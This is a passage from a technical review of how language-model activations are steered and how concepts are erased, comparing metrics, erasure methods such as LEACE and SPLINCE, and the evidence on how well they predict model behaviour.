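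Picozzi also found the largest gains at early and middle layers, but his were much bigger than FishBack's. He recomputed the Fisher and Euclidean directions after every step and added up the KL divergence along each path until it reached the same change in the objective. The Euclidean paths accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the Fisher paths. Perhaps the regularised direction does better when its angle to q isn't fixed, but the two studies also used different objectives, models and scores.

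He went beyond grammar to preferences for true statements and against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and for these he also built a reusable edit. He averaged G over four reference prompts, learned one update from four other training prompts, and applied it to eight new ones. Across four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the update shifted preferences on the new prompts in the intended direction, on average, in all 24 settings. It disturbed the reference text about 3 to 6 times less than a Euclidean update that produced the same change on the training prompts. The reference text was continuations of the four prompts used to define the metric, so this doesn't show how well unrelated text is protected. An averaged G is a single matrix for every x, so this is again the fixed-metric setting of linear erasure and probe steering.

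### Learning the geometry from data

The pullback metric comes from the network's computation. Other researchers fit a geometry to observed activations or outputs and move the activation along the shortest path between two points, which is usually curved. These edits are not affine maps of x.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in weekday order. A smooth curve through these points from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, while a straight line cuts across the middle of the loop.

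They describe the curved route as a shortest path under a metric that assigns greater length to paths through sparsely populated regions. At any single point this metric is a multiple of the identity, so it weights all directions equally, and for a small enough edit the shortest step to a given probe reading is the Euclidean one. The metric bends only long paths, so it is very different from G, which depends on direction even for the smallest step.

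Wurgaft and colleagues scored each route by how far, in total, the model's output distributions strayed along it from those the model produces without any edit. The curved route scored 0.34 for weekdays and the straight one 0.93. For ages the scores were 5.21 and 13.49, and the improvement averaged a factor of 2.8 over four tasks. The researchers then searched for activations that would move the outputs along their natural curve. The resulting paths resembled the curve fitted to the activations more than a straight line did, with R² between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, against 0.23 to 0.42 for the line. For ages the R² values were 0.47 and 0.24. On these tasks, a geometry based on activations and one based on outputs roughly agree.

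However, the network receives only the edited representation, and both routes end at the same average, so the full change from Monday to Thursday is the same edit either way. The curved route helps only when the editor stops partway or wants the points in between, much as dual steering helped at the halfway mark. It also requires a concept whose values have a known order and appear directly in the output. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work.

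*Curveball Steering*, a 2026 paper by Raval and colleagues, takes a related approach using kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of the data in nonlinear coordinates. A straight path in those coordinates is curved in x. Wang and colleagues object that both methods take their geometry from data and do not guarantee that the edit is optimal.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, approximate an output-based metric with a small neural network, the encoder. They train it so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the distance between the model's output distributions over a short list of tokens, such as the seven weekdays plus "other". The metric is EᵀE plus a small multiple of I, where E is the encoder's Jacobian. This method needs no labels for individual prompts and no assumption about the order of the values. For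 weekdays, they also computed the true pullback metric through the last few layers. The paths under the two metrics differed by 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and the encoder took about 30 seconds per path instead of three minutes.

On the same four tasks, compared with the better of two baselines, the encoder's paths kept the outputs 12 times closer to natural ones for weekdays and 2.4 times closer for months. They did worse for letters and ages, by factors of about 1.5 and 2.8. At the end of the path, the encoder gave the target answer a probability of 0.20 for weekdays and 0.79 for ages, compared with 0.05 and 0.14 for the baselines.

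The gap at the endpoint can't come from the metric, because every path ends at a prescribed average whatever metric shapes it. The encoder's method, however, overwrites all 4,096 coordinates of the representation, while the baselines overwrite only a 64-dimensional part. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders inside the same 64 dimensions, the results were indistinguishable from those of a straight line. They acknowledge the mismatch and leave the needed control, a straight line through all 4,096 coordinates, to later work. Until someone runs it, the gains on weekdays and months can't be credited to the learned geometry either.

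## Is it better to name the features to be preserved?

A metric protects other features only partially. Even COAST, which can weight features by importance, only increases the penalty for disturbing an important feature, so the smallest edit may still disturb it. A constraint can instead require the edit to leave a chosen quantity unchanged.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege and colleagues add such a constraint to linear erasure. They want to remove one concept, such as gender, without damaging the representation's information about a task, such as predicting a person's profession. They call the method SPLINCE in the published version and SPLICE in an earlier one.

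### Erasing one concept while protecting another

Let z be the label of the unwanted concept and y the label of the task. SPLINCE looks for the smallest affine edit with

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

The first condition is linear guardedness, as in LEACE. The second keeps every coordinate's covariance with the task label unchanged. If the task has two classes whose means differ by δ_y, the second condition becomes Pδ_y = δ_y, so the difference between the means keeps its length and direction after the edit.

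Put the columns of Σ_xz and Σ_xy side by side in a matrix C, and let D = P − I as before. The two conditions combine into DC = B, where B contains −Σ_xz followed by zeros. Each row of D again has its own conditions, so M drops out here too, and the earlier formula gives the edit directly:

P = I − [Σ_xz, 0] (CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁻¹ CᵀΣ⁻¹

(If some columns of C are redundant, as they are when a label has one entry per class, we drop them first.) For a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no task, this simplifies to

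r(x) = x − δ · aᵀ(x − μ) / (aᵀδ)

a = Σ⁻¹(δ − κδ_y), where κ = δ_yᵀΣ⁻¹δ / (δ_yᵀΣ⁻¹δ_y)

LEACE has the same form, with the probe a = Σ⁻¹δ. Both edits move x along the mean difference δ, and they differ only in the probe, which sets how far x moves. SPLINCE's probe satisfies aᵀδ_y = 0, so the two task groups move by the same amount on average and the gap between their means does not change.

In the running example, Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and δ = (1, 0). Suppose the task has balanced classes and δ_y = (0.5, 1). The probe a is then proportional to (2, −1). The table compares SPLINCE with two other erasers.

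| Eraser | (x₁, x₂) becomes | δ_y becomes | Mean squared Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| SPLINCE | (x₂/2, x₂) | (0.5, 1) | 1.25 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | (0, 1) | 2 |

A solution exists only if the columns of Σ_xz and the columns of Σ_xy span no common direction. If δ and δ_y were parallel, P would have to both delete and keep the same direction.

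The second condition preserves a covariance, but the edit can still change a probe's reading on individual inputs. In this example, the least-squares probe for the task is −x₁ + 3x₂, up to scale. The SPLINCE edit moves the representation (1, 0) to (0, 0), which changes its reading from −1 to 0. Across inputs, these changes are uncorrelated with the task label. No edit could keep this reading for every input and still erase the concept, because the reading is correlated with the concept.

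### When the choice of eraser disappears

LEACE, SPLINCE and the orthogonal projection all have the same null space, the span of the columns of Σ_xz. Holstege and colleagues include a theorem on projections that share a null space, and it rests on simple linear algebra. If P₁ and P₂ are two such projections, P₂ sends x − P₂x to zero, so P₁ does too, and P₁x = P₁P₂x. A linear reader with weights w on P₁x therefore gives the same output as one with weights P₁ᵀw on P₂x. The same holds with the two projections exchanged.

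So a linear reader can compute the same set of functions from both edited representations. A new reader fitted after the edit, without any penalty on its weights, will make the same predictions whichever of these erasers we used. In the example, all three leave only multiples of x₂, which a new reader can rescale freely. In the biography test of LEACE, a re-fitted profession classifier reached 78.1%. By the same reasoning, SPLINCE would have given the same figure without regularisation.

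The choice of edit matters when the reader stays fixed. With the task probe −x₁ + 3x₂, the average gap between the two task groups is 2.5 both before the edit and after SPLINCE, but 2 after LEACE and 3 after the orthogonal projection. A fixed reader with a threshold tuned to the original data can therefore behave differently after each edit. SPLINCE preserves the average gap for every fixed linear reader, since wᵀPδ_y = wᵀδ_y for any w. But it doesn't preserve the variance of the readings, which rises from 5 to 6.25 for this probe, so the groups overlap more than before.

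Regularisation also makes the methods differ again, but SPLINCE does not always do best. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of squared weights, and the smallest sum that recovers x₂ is 0.5 after LEACE, 0.8 after SPLINCE and 1 after the orthogonal projection. LEACE has the lowest penalty here because it writes x₂ into both coordinates. The order could change with a different task or covariance.

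Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperforms earlier methods on Bias in Bios, the biography data from the LEACE test, and on Winobias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype. By the theorem, any advantage over LEACE must come from readers that were fixed or regularised, or from incomplete training, because an unregularised linear reader fitted to convergence makes the same predictions after either edit. Most edits to language models leave the later layers fixed, so the fixed-reader case matters more in practice.

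### The price of exact preservation

The proof of the stretching bound in *Hidden not Deleted* shows where the cost of protecting a direction comes from. Let u be the unit direction to keep, v the unit direction to delete, and ρ their cosine. Write

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

where s is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The map sends v to zero, so u survives only through s. To get u back at full length, the map has to send s to u/√(1 − ρ²), which is longer than s unless ρ is zero.

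*Hidden not Deleted* also covers edits that are allowed small errors. If the map deletes v completely and never more than doubles a vector's length, its error on u is at least 13% of u's length at ρ = 0.9 and at least 72% at ρ = 0.99.

A second drawback of SPLINCE is that it can make larger edits than LEACE. We can compute the ratio exactly when the concept and the task each have two classes. Let ρ now be the correlation, over the data, between the outputs of the two least-squares probes, Σ⁻¹δ for the concept and Σ⁻¹δ_y for the task. This equals the cosine between δ and δ_y after whitening. The mean squared size of the SPLINCE edit is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of the LEACE edit, whatever the metric. In the example, ρ² is 0.2, so the ratio is 1.25, as in the table above.

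| ρ | Stretch of some vector, at least | Mean squared change, SPLINCE relative to LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 50.3 |

Preserving a named feature increases the change in features that nobody named. Both edits move x along δ, so the mean squared change in a linear reading with fixed weights f is (fᵀδ)² times a factor that depends on the probe. Switching from LEACE to SPLINCE multiplies this change by 1/(1 − ρ²) for every f. The two methods therefore change the same readings, but the changes SPLINCE makes are larger and uncorrelated with y.

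With several named tasks, ρ² is the share of the concept probe's variance that the task probes jointly explain. Adding a task can increase this share but never reduce it, so a long list of protected features may make the edit worse for everything else, even if each feature overlaps only slightly with the concept.

### What happens when two features share a direction

When ρ is −1 or 1, no linear map can delete one feature and keep the other. *Hidden not Deleted* studies this case in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others. The researchers fixed the compression so that two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions, then tried to remove B.

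The AUROC measures how well the output for B separates inputs with B from inputs without it, and is 0.5 for a guess and 1 for perfect separation. In 30 such networks, LEACE lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.502, but the mean squared error on A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0440. An output that is always zero would have an expected error of about 0.041, so erasing B also left the network with essentially no useful output for A. SPLINCE has no solution here, because the covariances with A and with B lie along the same line.

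A nonlinear edit can separate the two. The researchers left the compression alone and trained the network to keep its output for B small. B's AUROC fell to 0.504, and the error on A stayed at 0.0203. But this only hid B behind the output's activation function, which turns negative scores into zero. In a larger set of 100 networks, restoring one number, the bias of B's output, raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815, so the edit that preserved A had not erased B from the representation.

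When the researchers also let the compression change, training only the *other* 15 outputs was enough to weaken B. The vector that carries B into the hidden state shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, and a linear probe's AUROC for B fell from 0.867 to 0.508. A classifier built from decision trees could still detect B, with an AUROC of 0.718, down from 0.931 before any suppression. B is independent of the other features, so its contribution only adds noise to their reconstruction, and training removes it. When the same training ran with B set to zero in every input, the vector kept its length.

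Opposite directions can also arise without anyone imposing them. The researchers trained 1,200 networks from scratch and counted those in which A and B had a cosine below −0.9. They found 13 in 240 when A and B occurred independently and 116 in 240 when the two never occurred together. The second setting also made both features somewhat rarer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence. The networks were tiny and the features synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how often concepts that people care about overlap this closely in a language model.

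### Reducing the overlap before erasing

If the overlap between concept and task causes the damage, one could try to reduce it first. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, do this with a learned transformation of the representation. They score each concept by how much a probe improves on a constant guess, and measure interference as the fraction of one concept's score that disappears when LEACE erases another. They use these overlaps to build a summary of which concepts are present and how they are connected. The user edits this summary, for instance by weakening the connection between gender and profession, and training adjusts the transformation until the representation matches the edited summary.

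With least-squares probes and two yes-or-no labels, the interference is ρ², where ρ is again the correlation between the two probes. In the running example, the task probe explains 31.25% of the variance of y before the edit and 25% after it, a loss of one fifth. SPLINCE loses the same amount as LEACE, because a new reader can compute the same functions after either edit. An invertible linear transformation wouldn't reduce the interference either, because it changes δ, δ_y and Σ together and leaves ρ the same. A transformation that reduces it has to be nonlinear or discard part of the representation.

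Applied before existing erasure methods, the transformation raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, with a similar amount of concept information remaining. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever subgroup the classifier handles worst, such as women in a profession where most of the training examples are men. The gain is large, but the method lacks the guarantee that makes LEACE and SPLINCE attractive, because Pont and Garth choose the transformation to reach a target pattern of concepts rather than to be the smallest possible edit. It seems better suited to a classifier trained afterwards than to a language model whose remaining layers expect the original representation.

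### Setting several traits at once

In steering, naming features means specifying a value for each one. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, worked mostly with Llama 2 7B Chat and traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. The steering vectors for these two traits have a correlation of 0.87, so adding one also moves the representation far along the other.

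Put k steering vectors, scaled to unit length, into the columns of a matrix U. Any representation can then be written as

x = Uz + r, where z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀx

Here z contains k coordinates, one for each trait, and r is the part of x perpendicular to all the steering vectors. The method replaces z with the desired values and leaves r unchanged. It also rescales each coordinate so that −1 stands for the average example without the trait and +1 for the average example with it, after adjusting these endpoints to the range over which steering works. Because the method sets each coordinate instead of adding to it, applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

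Unlike SPLINCE, this edit depends on the metric, because it fixes only k coordinates of one representation. Leaving r unchanged gives the smallest edit only in Euclidean distance. Under the Mahalanobis metric, the smallest edit that fixes the same k coordinates would usually change r too.

The coordinates are also independent only by definition. Changing the power coordinate alone still moves x along the power vector, as ordinary steering does. The coordination coordinate stays the same, but a later layer that reads coordination through a dot product with the coordination steering vector would register 0.87 of the movement.

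Ogasawara and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions. They scored each trait by the difference in logits between the answer that shows it and the one that doesn't. The next table averages over ten ordered pairs of traits with correlations of 0.62 to 0.87. "Sensitivity" is how much one trait's score varies as the other's strength changes, and "range" is how far the first trait's score can move while the other is held at −1 or +1.

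| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other trait at −1 | Range, other trait at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting one dot product, then the other | 0.98 or 0.36 | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting both coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

The second method has two sensitivity values because the order of its steps matters. Its sensitivity is 0.98 if the measured trait comes first and 0.36 if it comes last, since the later step partly undoes the earlier one. Setting both coordinates removes this dependence. Most of the improvement in range, however, comes from setting a value instead of adding a vector. Separating the coordinates adds 0.47 at one end and nothing at the other.

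The same pattern appeared on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the researchers steered for truthfulness and against toxicity and bias. On the truthfulness benchmark, the unsteered model scored 63.0%, setting plain dot products gave 84.0%, and setting the separated coordinates gave 78.5%. Setting plain dot products also scored slightly better on the other two benchmarks. The researchers couldn't reproduce the data split of MAT-Steer, the main earlier method for steering several traits, so the results don't show whether their approach is better than MAT-Steer.

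Ogasawara and colleagues also tried to make Llama 2 less sycophantic while keeping it warm. Without steering, it chose the sycophantic answer 85.0% of the time and the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered these figures to 46.0% and 26.5%. They then steered both traits, with sycophancy at −1 and warmth at +1. The model chose the sycophantic answer 51.5% of the time whether they added the two vectors or set the coordinates, but it chose the warm answer 30.0% of the time with the first method and 43.0% with the second. Setting the coordinates therefore preserved more warmth, but the model was still much less warm than without steering, even though the warmth coordinate was at the top of its range. They suspect that many of their training examples contained both traits, and the region of warm but unsycophantic representations held almost no examples.

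## Does optimality under a metric predict how the model behaves?

A mathematically optimal edit can still have unwelcome effects. LEACE satisfies its constraint exactly, with the smallest mean squared change of any affine eraser. The FishBack direction minimises the change in the next-token prediction, which is closer to behaviour, but only in an approximation that holds for small steps.

In experiments, these guarantees have predicted model behavior only in some respects. The exact constraint gives little protection once a nonlinear layer processes the edited representation. LEACE's small edits did disturb the model less than an older eraser's in all seven language models tested. The local approximation gives good directions well beyond the distance at which it is provably accurate, but it has poorly predicted how much a better metric helps.

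### What an exact constraint covers

One result in *LEACE* comes close to a statement about behaviour. A concept is linearly guarded exactly when every linear function of the representation has the same average for every class, a condition called statistical parity. At the final layer, each token's score is a linear function of λ, so if we erase a concept there, each token's average score is the same for texts with and without the concept.

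The probabilities can still differ. Suppose only two tokens are possible. In texts without the concept, the first token's score is always 2 below the second's, so its probability is 12%. In texts with the concept, its score is 6 below the second's half of the time and 2 above it the other half. On average its score is 2 below the second's in both groups, but its average probability is 44% in texts with the concept. Belrose and colleagues mention a similar leak from earlier work, in which a second classifier stacked on the softmax probabilities of a logistic regression can recover information erased from the regression's input.

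At earlier layers, the network's own nonlinearities do the same thing. Suppose that after LEACE some coordinate is normally distributed with mean zero in both groups, but has a standard deviation of 1 without the concept and 2 with it. After a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the coordinate averages 0.40 without the concept and 0.80 with it. The difference in spread has become a difference in means, which a linear map in the next layer can use.

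Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to remove such leftovers in stages. They first apply LEACE, then delete two directions in which the covariances of the two groups differ most. This second step is a reduced version of Singh and colleagues' covariance matching. They then train a small neural network to predict the concept from the edited vectors, and move each vector to weaken the signal the network relies on. Every eight rounds they train a new network from scratch, because it may find traces that the old one missed.

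To protect other information, they keep only the part of each move that lies along directions in which nearby unedited representations vary, and they cap its length at a fraction of the average distance to those neighbours. Within the permitted directions, they multiply each component of the network's gradient by the local spread σ. This choice lies between the Euclidean direction, which uses no multiplier, and the Mahalanobis direction for the local covariance, which multiplies by σ². Because the local covariance changes from point to point, the argument that the metric is irrelevant to linear erasure doesn't apply here.

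Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings, covering 13 language models with three concepts each and 40 attributes of face images. They report that adding the iterative stage to LEACE and two other erasers consistently reduced what a nonlinear probe could recover, with little harm to other concepts. But they measured both effects with probes trained on the edited vectors. Such probes measure what information can still be recovered, but a language model may use more or less of it than a probe does.

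No theorem establishes when a network that uses the edited representation will be unable to recover the erased concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that a concept can't be hidden from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They point out that, in the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

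### Does a smaller edit disturb the model less?

LEACE is the smallest affine eraser under every fixed metric. If the disturbance to a model's predictions were a fixed quadratic function of the displacement, LEACE would therefore disturb them least, whichever function it was. So for erasure, we can make a prediction about behaviour without choosing a metric.

The language-model tests in the 2023 LEACE paper are relevant to this prediction. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of seven models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, applying each before computing the next layer's representations. Fitting them all on the unedited model could fail, because an edit at one layer changes the distribution at every later one. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech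 labels. The team used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to measure the loss.

They compared LEACE with SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older method that removes the same directions by orthogonal projection. As a control, they also removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the loss in bits per byte. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

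| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

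LEACE raised the loss less than SAL in all seven models, as the theory predicts. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL does more collateral damage, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech.

There is a good reason to call the difference damage. LEACE and SAL have the same null space, so at the first edited layer they leave exactly the same traces of part of speech, linear or not. They differ in the form in which the frozen later layers receive what is left. (After the first layer, the two edited models drift apart and the argument no longer holds exactly.)

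The comparison doesn't show which property of LEACE explains its advantage, though. Besides ignoring correlations between coordinates, SAL has no bias term, so it doesn't restore the mean. Suppose the mean in the running example were (3, 0) instead of the origin. The mean squared Euclidean change would still be 1 for LEACE and 2 for an orthogonal projection that restores the mean. For SAL it would be 11, because SAL also shifts the mean by 3. An orthogonal projection with a bias term would have separated the two causes, but the paper doesn't include one.

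The absolute figures are harder to interpret than the ranking. A model that uses part of speech should predict worse without it, so part of the rise in loss may be the effect the researchers wanted to measure. That effect is very unlikely to explain the whole rise, because three of the four Pythia models predicted worse than a table of token frequencies after LEACE, and all seven models did after SAL. Losing the distinction between nouns and verbs might reduce a model to guessing, but a higher loss than the frequency table's means its predictions had become misleading.

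The random control is also weaker than it looks because it matches the number of directions deleted but not the size of the edit. About 17 random directions out of LLaMA-7B's 4,096 contain 0.4% of the representation's variance on average, while the directions in which parts of speech differ probably contain much more. COAST's reported correlation between damage and accuracy has a related weakness, since it pools edits of very different strengths.

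Another experiment shows how the size of an edit can change a scientific conclusion. In amnesic probing, researchers erase a concept from one layer and measure how much worse the model predicts, to learn whether that layer's copy of the concept matters. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier amnesic probing study of BERT, again with part of speech as the concept. The earlier study used INLP, the iterative method from the biography test. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common tag. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and erased the concept completely.

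With INLP, the damage to BERT's predictions peaked at layer 6. With LEACE, accuracy and loss changed only mildly up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. Linear probes predicted part of speech best at even earlier layers. Someone using INLP would have concluded that the model uses grammar in its middle layers, though much of the damage may have come from deleting nearly half of the representation.

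The theorem covers each layer separately, so no result shows that the whole sequence of edits is minimal. The behavioural measures are also coarse. Belrose and colleagues call for tests with much narrower concepts, and for behavioural measures that show whether a scrubbed network changes as expected.

### How much can the wrong metric cost?

Steering to a probe reading does require a metric, and the formulas of Wang and colleagues imply what a wrong choice costs. Suppose the editor uses the smallest edit under M, while the change in the predictions actually depends on G. The edit is ρM⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q), and we can compute its squared length under G. Dividing by the smallest possible value, ρ²/(qᵀG⁻¹q), gives

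R = (qᵀM⁻¹GM⁻¹q)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀM⁻¹q)²

R is 1 when the edit is as good as the best one and larger otherwise. The size of the desired change, ρ, cancels, and so does the overall scale of either metric.

To see how large R can get, rescale the space so that M becomes the identity. G then becomes K = M^(−1/2)GM^(−1/2), and the probe becomes u = M^(−1/2)q. Let kᵢ be the eigenvalues of K, and let pᵢ be the share of u's squared length that lies along the i-th eigenvector. Then

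R = (Σ pᵢkᵢ)(Σ pᵢ/kᵢ)

If a is the smallest eigenvalue and b the largest, each 1/kᵢ is at most (a + b − kᵢ)/(ab), because the curve 1/k lies below the straight line between its endpoints. Writing m for Σ pᵢkᵢ, we get R ≤ m(a + b − m)/(ab). This is largest when m is halfway between a and b, so

R ≤ (κ + 1)² / 4κ, where κ = b/a

This is Kantorovich's inequality. The number κ is the condition number of the mismatch between the two metrics, and it equals 1 only if G is a multiple of M.

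For the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", the table gives κ, the bound and R for the three fixed directions. The last column compares exact KL divergences after a long edit that reverses the original odds of eight to one. The reference for this comparison is, among representations with the reversed odds, the one that changes the prediction least.

| Direction | κ | Upper bound on R | R, tiny step | Exact ratio, odds reversed |
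|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 6.3 | 2.11 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| Causal | 2.4 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Fisher, never updated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |

So a tiny Euclidean step changes the prediction 1.8 times as much as necessary, and a tiny causal step 1.15 times as much. In this example, the bound is close to the actual ratio. For large κ, the bound is roughly κ/4, which would be as high as 24 million for the pullback metrics measured in GPT-2 Small. The median gain Wang and colleagues measured on that model was a factor of 1.30. Their score differs from R because it counts only off-target tokens and their edit departs from the formula, but such differences don't explain a gap that wide.

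The bound describes the worst possible probe, which has equal components along the eigenvectors of K with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If the probe lies along a single eigenvector, R is 1 whatever κ is. In a synthetic softmax model, Wang and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.82 between the Euclidean and Fisher costs, and the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the condition number. A badly conditioned metric makes a large gain possible, but the actual gain depends on the probe's direction.

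Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B by correlating the gain in each case with a measure of how the probe aligns with the eigenvectors of G. At the early layers, where the pullback metric gave a clear advantage, the rank correlations were near zero, so the theory did not predict the size of the gain there. At the deepest layers, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.62, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the theory, but the average advantage was no longer significant.

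### Long steps

The last column of the table covers an edit that leaves the region where a quadratic cost is accurate. The Fisher direction's cost is now 5% above the minimum, and the Euclidean direction's excess has fallen from 80% to 22%. The causal direction has no excess cost, but only because its errors cancel at this target. The ranking could change in any model whose metric varies along the path of the edit.

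Wang and colleagues prove that the quadratic cost is accurate, to within a chosen fraction, up to a distance proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of G in the subspace being edited. The optimal edit favours directions with small eigenvalues, because moving along them adds little to the quadratic cost, but those small eigenvalues also shorten the distance over which the guarantee holds. Directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero add nothing to the quadratic cost, yet a long step along them may still change the prediction through higher-order terms. Wang and colleagues avoid these directions by choosing the shortest of the edits with equal quadratic cost.

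The computed direction kept working far beyond the proven radius, at least in the synthetic model. FishBack makes long edits in many short steps, and the closed-form theorem covers each step but not the whole path.

### Directions that vary but do nothing

Metrics based on activation covariance assume that how much a direction varies indicates how much it matters, which is a separate issue from step size. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this assumption can fail in subspace patching, which replaces a representation's component along some direction with the component from another input. If the model then answers as if it had received the other input, researchers often conclude that the direction carries the relevant feature.

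Suppose a network's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for those without it, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Replacing the whole activation (−1, 0) with (1, 0) doesn't change the output, since the dormant coordinate stays at 0.

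Suppose we now patch only along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have components −1/√2 and 1/√2 along it, so the patch adds (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The output changes because the patch moved the dormant coordinate, which was the same for both inputs. The coordinate that differed between them has no influence on the output. The experiment can therefore give the false impression that the diagonal is where the concept is represented.

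Such pairs are easy to find in the hidden activations of MLP layers, because the matrix that follows discards many directions. In GPT-2 Small it maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Using gradient descent, they found a direction in an MLP layer that appeared to encode the position of the names, although an earlier analysis had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

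Suppose the dormant coordinate in the example varies slightly, with variance 0.01 against 1 for the disconnected coordinate, and the probe reads the sum of the two. The smallest edit that raises the reading by 1 depends on the metric. The Mahalanobis edit moves the dormant coordinate by 0.01, so the output hardly changes. The Euclidean edit moves it by 0.5. The edit with M = Σ moves it by 0.99, about ten of its standard deviations, and the effect on the output is very large.

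An edit that is minimal under an output-based metric can still fail if the probe is wrong. The pullback metric G assigns zero length to changes in the disconnected coordinate, so the smallest edit that raises this reading moves only that coordinate and has no effect on the output. The probe must also come from the model's computation. FishBack's probe does, because it is carried back through the later layers and therefore has no weight on a coordinate that doesn't affect them.

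The two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both vary with the concept and push the output in opposite directions, so the layer may instead contain two real representations that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible, since their evidence suggests that such a pair would have to exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. They don't reject subspace patching, and in the same task they found a direction that does carry the position information, which they confirmed with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that the residual stream, where most steering takes place, is less prone to the illusion.

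### Does the length of a representation matter?

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) tested more directly whether a geometric quantity predicts an effect on the output. They took feature directions from a sparse autoencoder and deleted them, one at a time, from representations in Qwen3-8B. For each token, they measured the effect as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the deletion. They then compared how well this effect correlated with the dot product of the representation and the feature direction, and with the cosine of the angle between them. The two quantities differ only by a factor of the representation's length.

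The cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. The test favours the dot product, because deleting a direction moves the representation by exactly that amount. But part of the cosine's overall advantage comes from mixing long representations with short ones. When Naihin and Stambler compared only tokens whose representations had similar lengths, the cosine's success rate was between 40 and 70%.

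A second experiment, which didn't involve an autoencoder, swapped either the directions or the lengths of the two representations in 500 random pairs of tokens at each of the three layers. Swapping directions changed the predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths, with larger ratios at deeper layers. A large ratio is unsurprising, because swapping directions replaces everything the representation held. In a milder comparison, a random new direction had 2.2 times the effect of rescaling the length at layer 9, and 11.6 times the effect at layer 27.

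The likely cause is RMSNorm, which divides a representation by its length before each attention or MLP layer. A small step along x changes only the length, so those layers receive the same input. But the residual stream carries the step forward unchanged, and this can alter how much weight later additions have, as Wang and colleagues show for a similar operation. In models with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, the cosine's advantage disappeared in deep layers. In Pythia and Falcon models, the share of features on which the cosine had the advantage fell from about 90% at shallow layers to between 40 and 57% at deep ones.

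These experiments compare two ways of reading a feature, neither of which is the causal inner product, but they still show a limitation of any fixed metric. RMSNorm ignores changes along x, and the direction of x differs from one representation to the next. If a matrix M assigned a small length to steps along one representation, it would assign the same small length to those steps at another representation, where they change the direction of x and hence the prediction. In such a model, a metric that tracks behaviour has to vary with x, as the pullback metric does.
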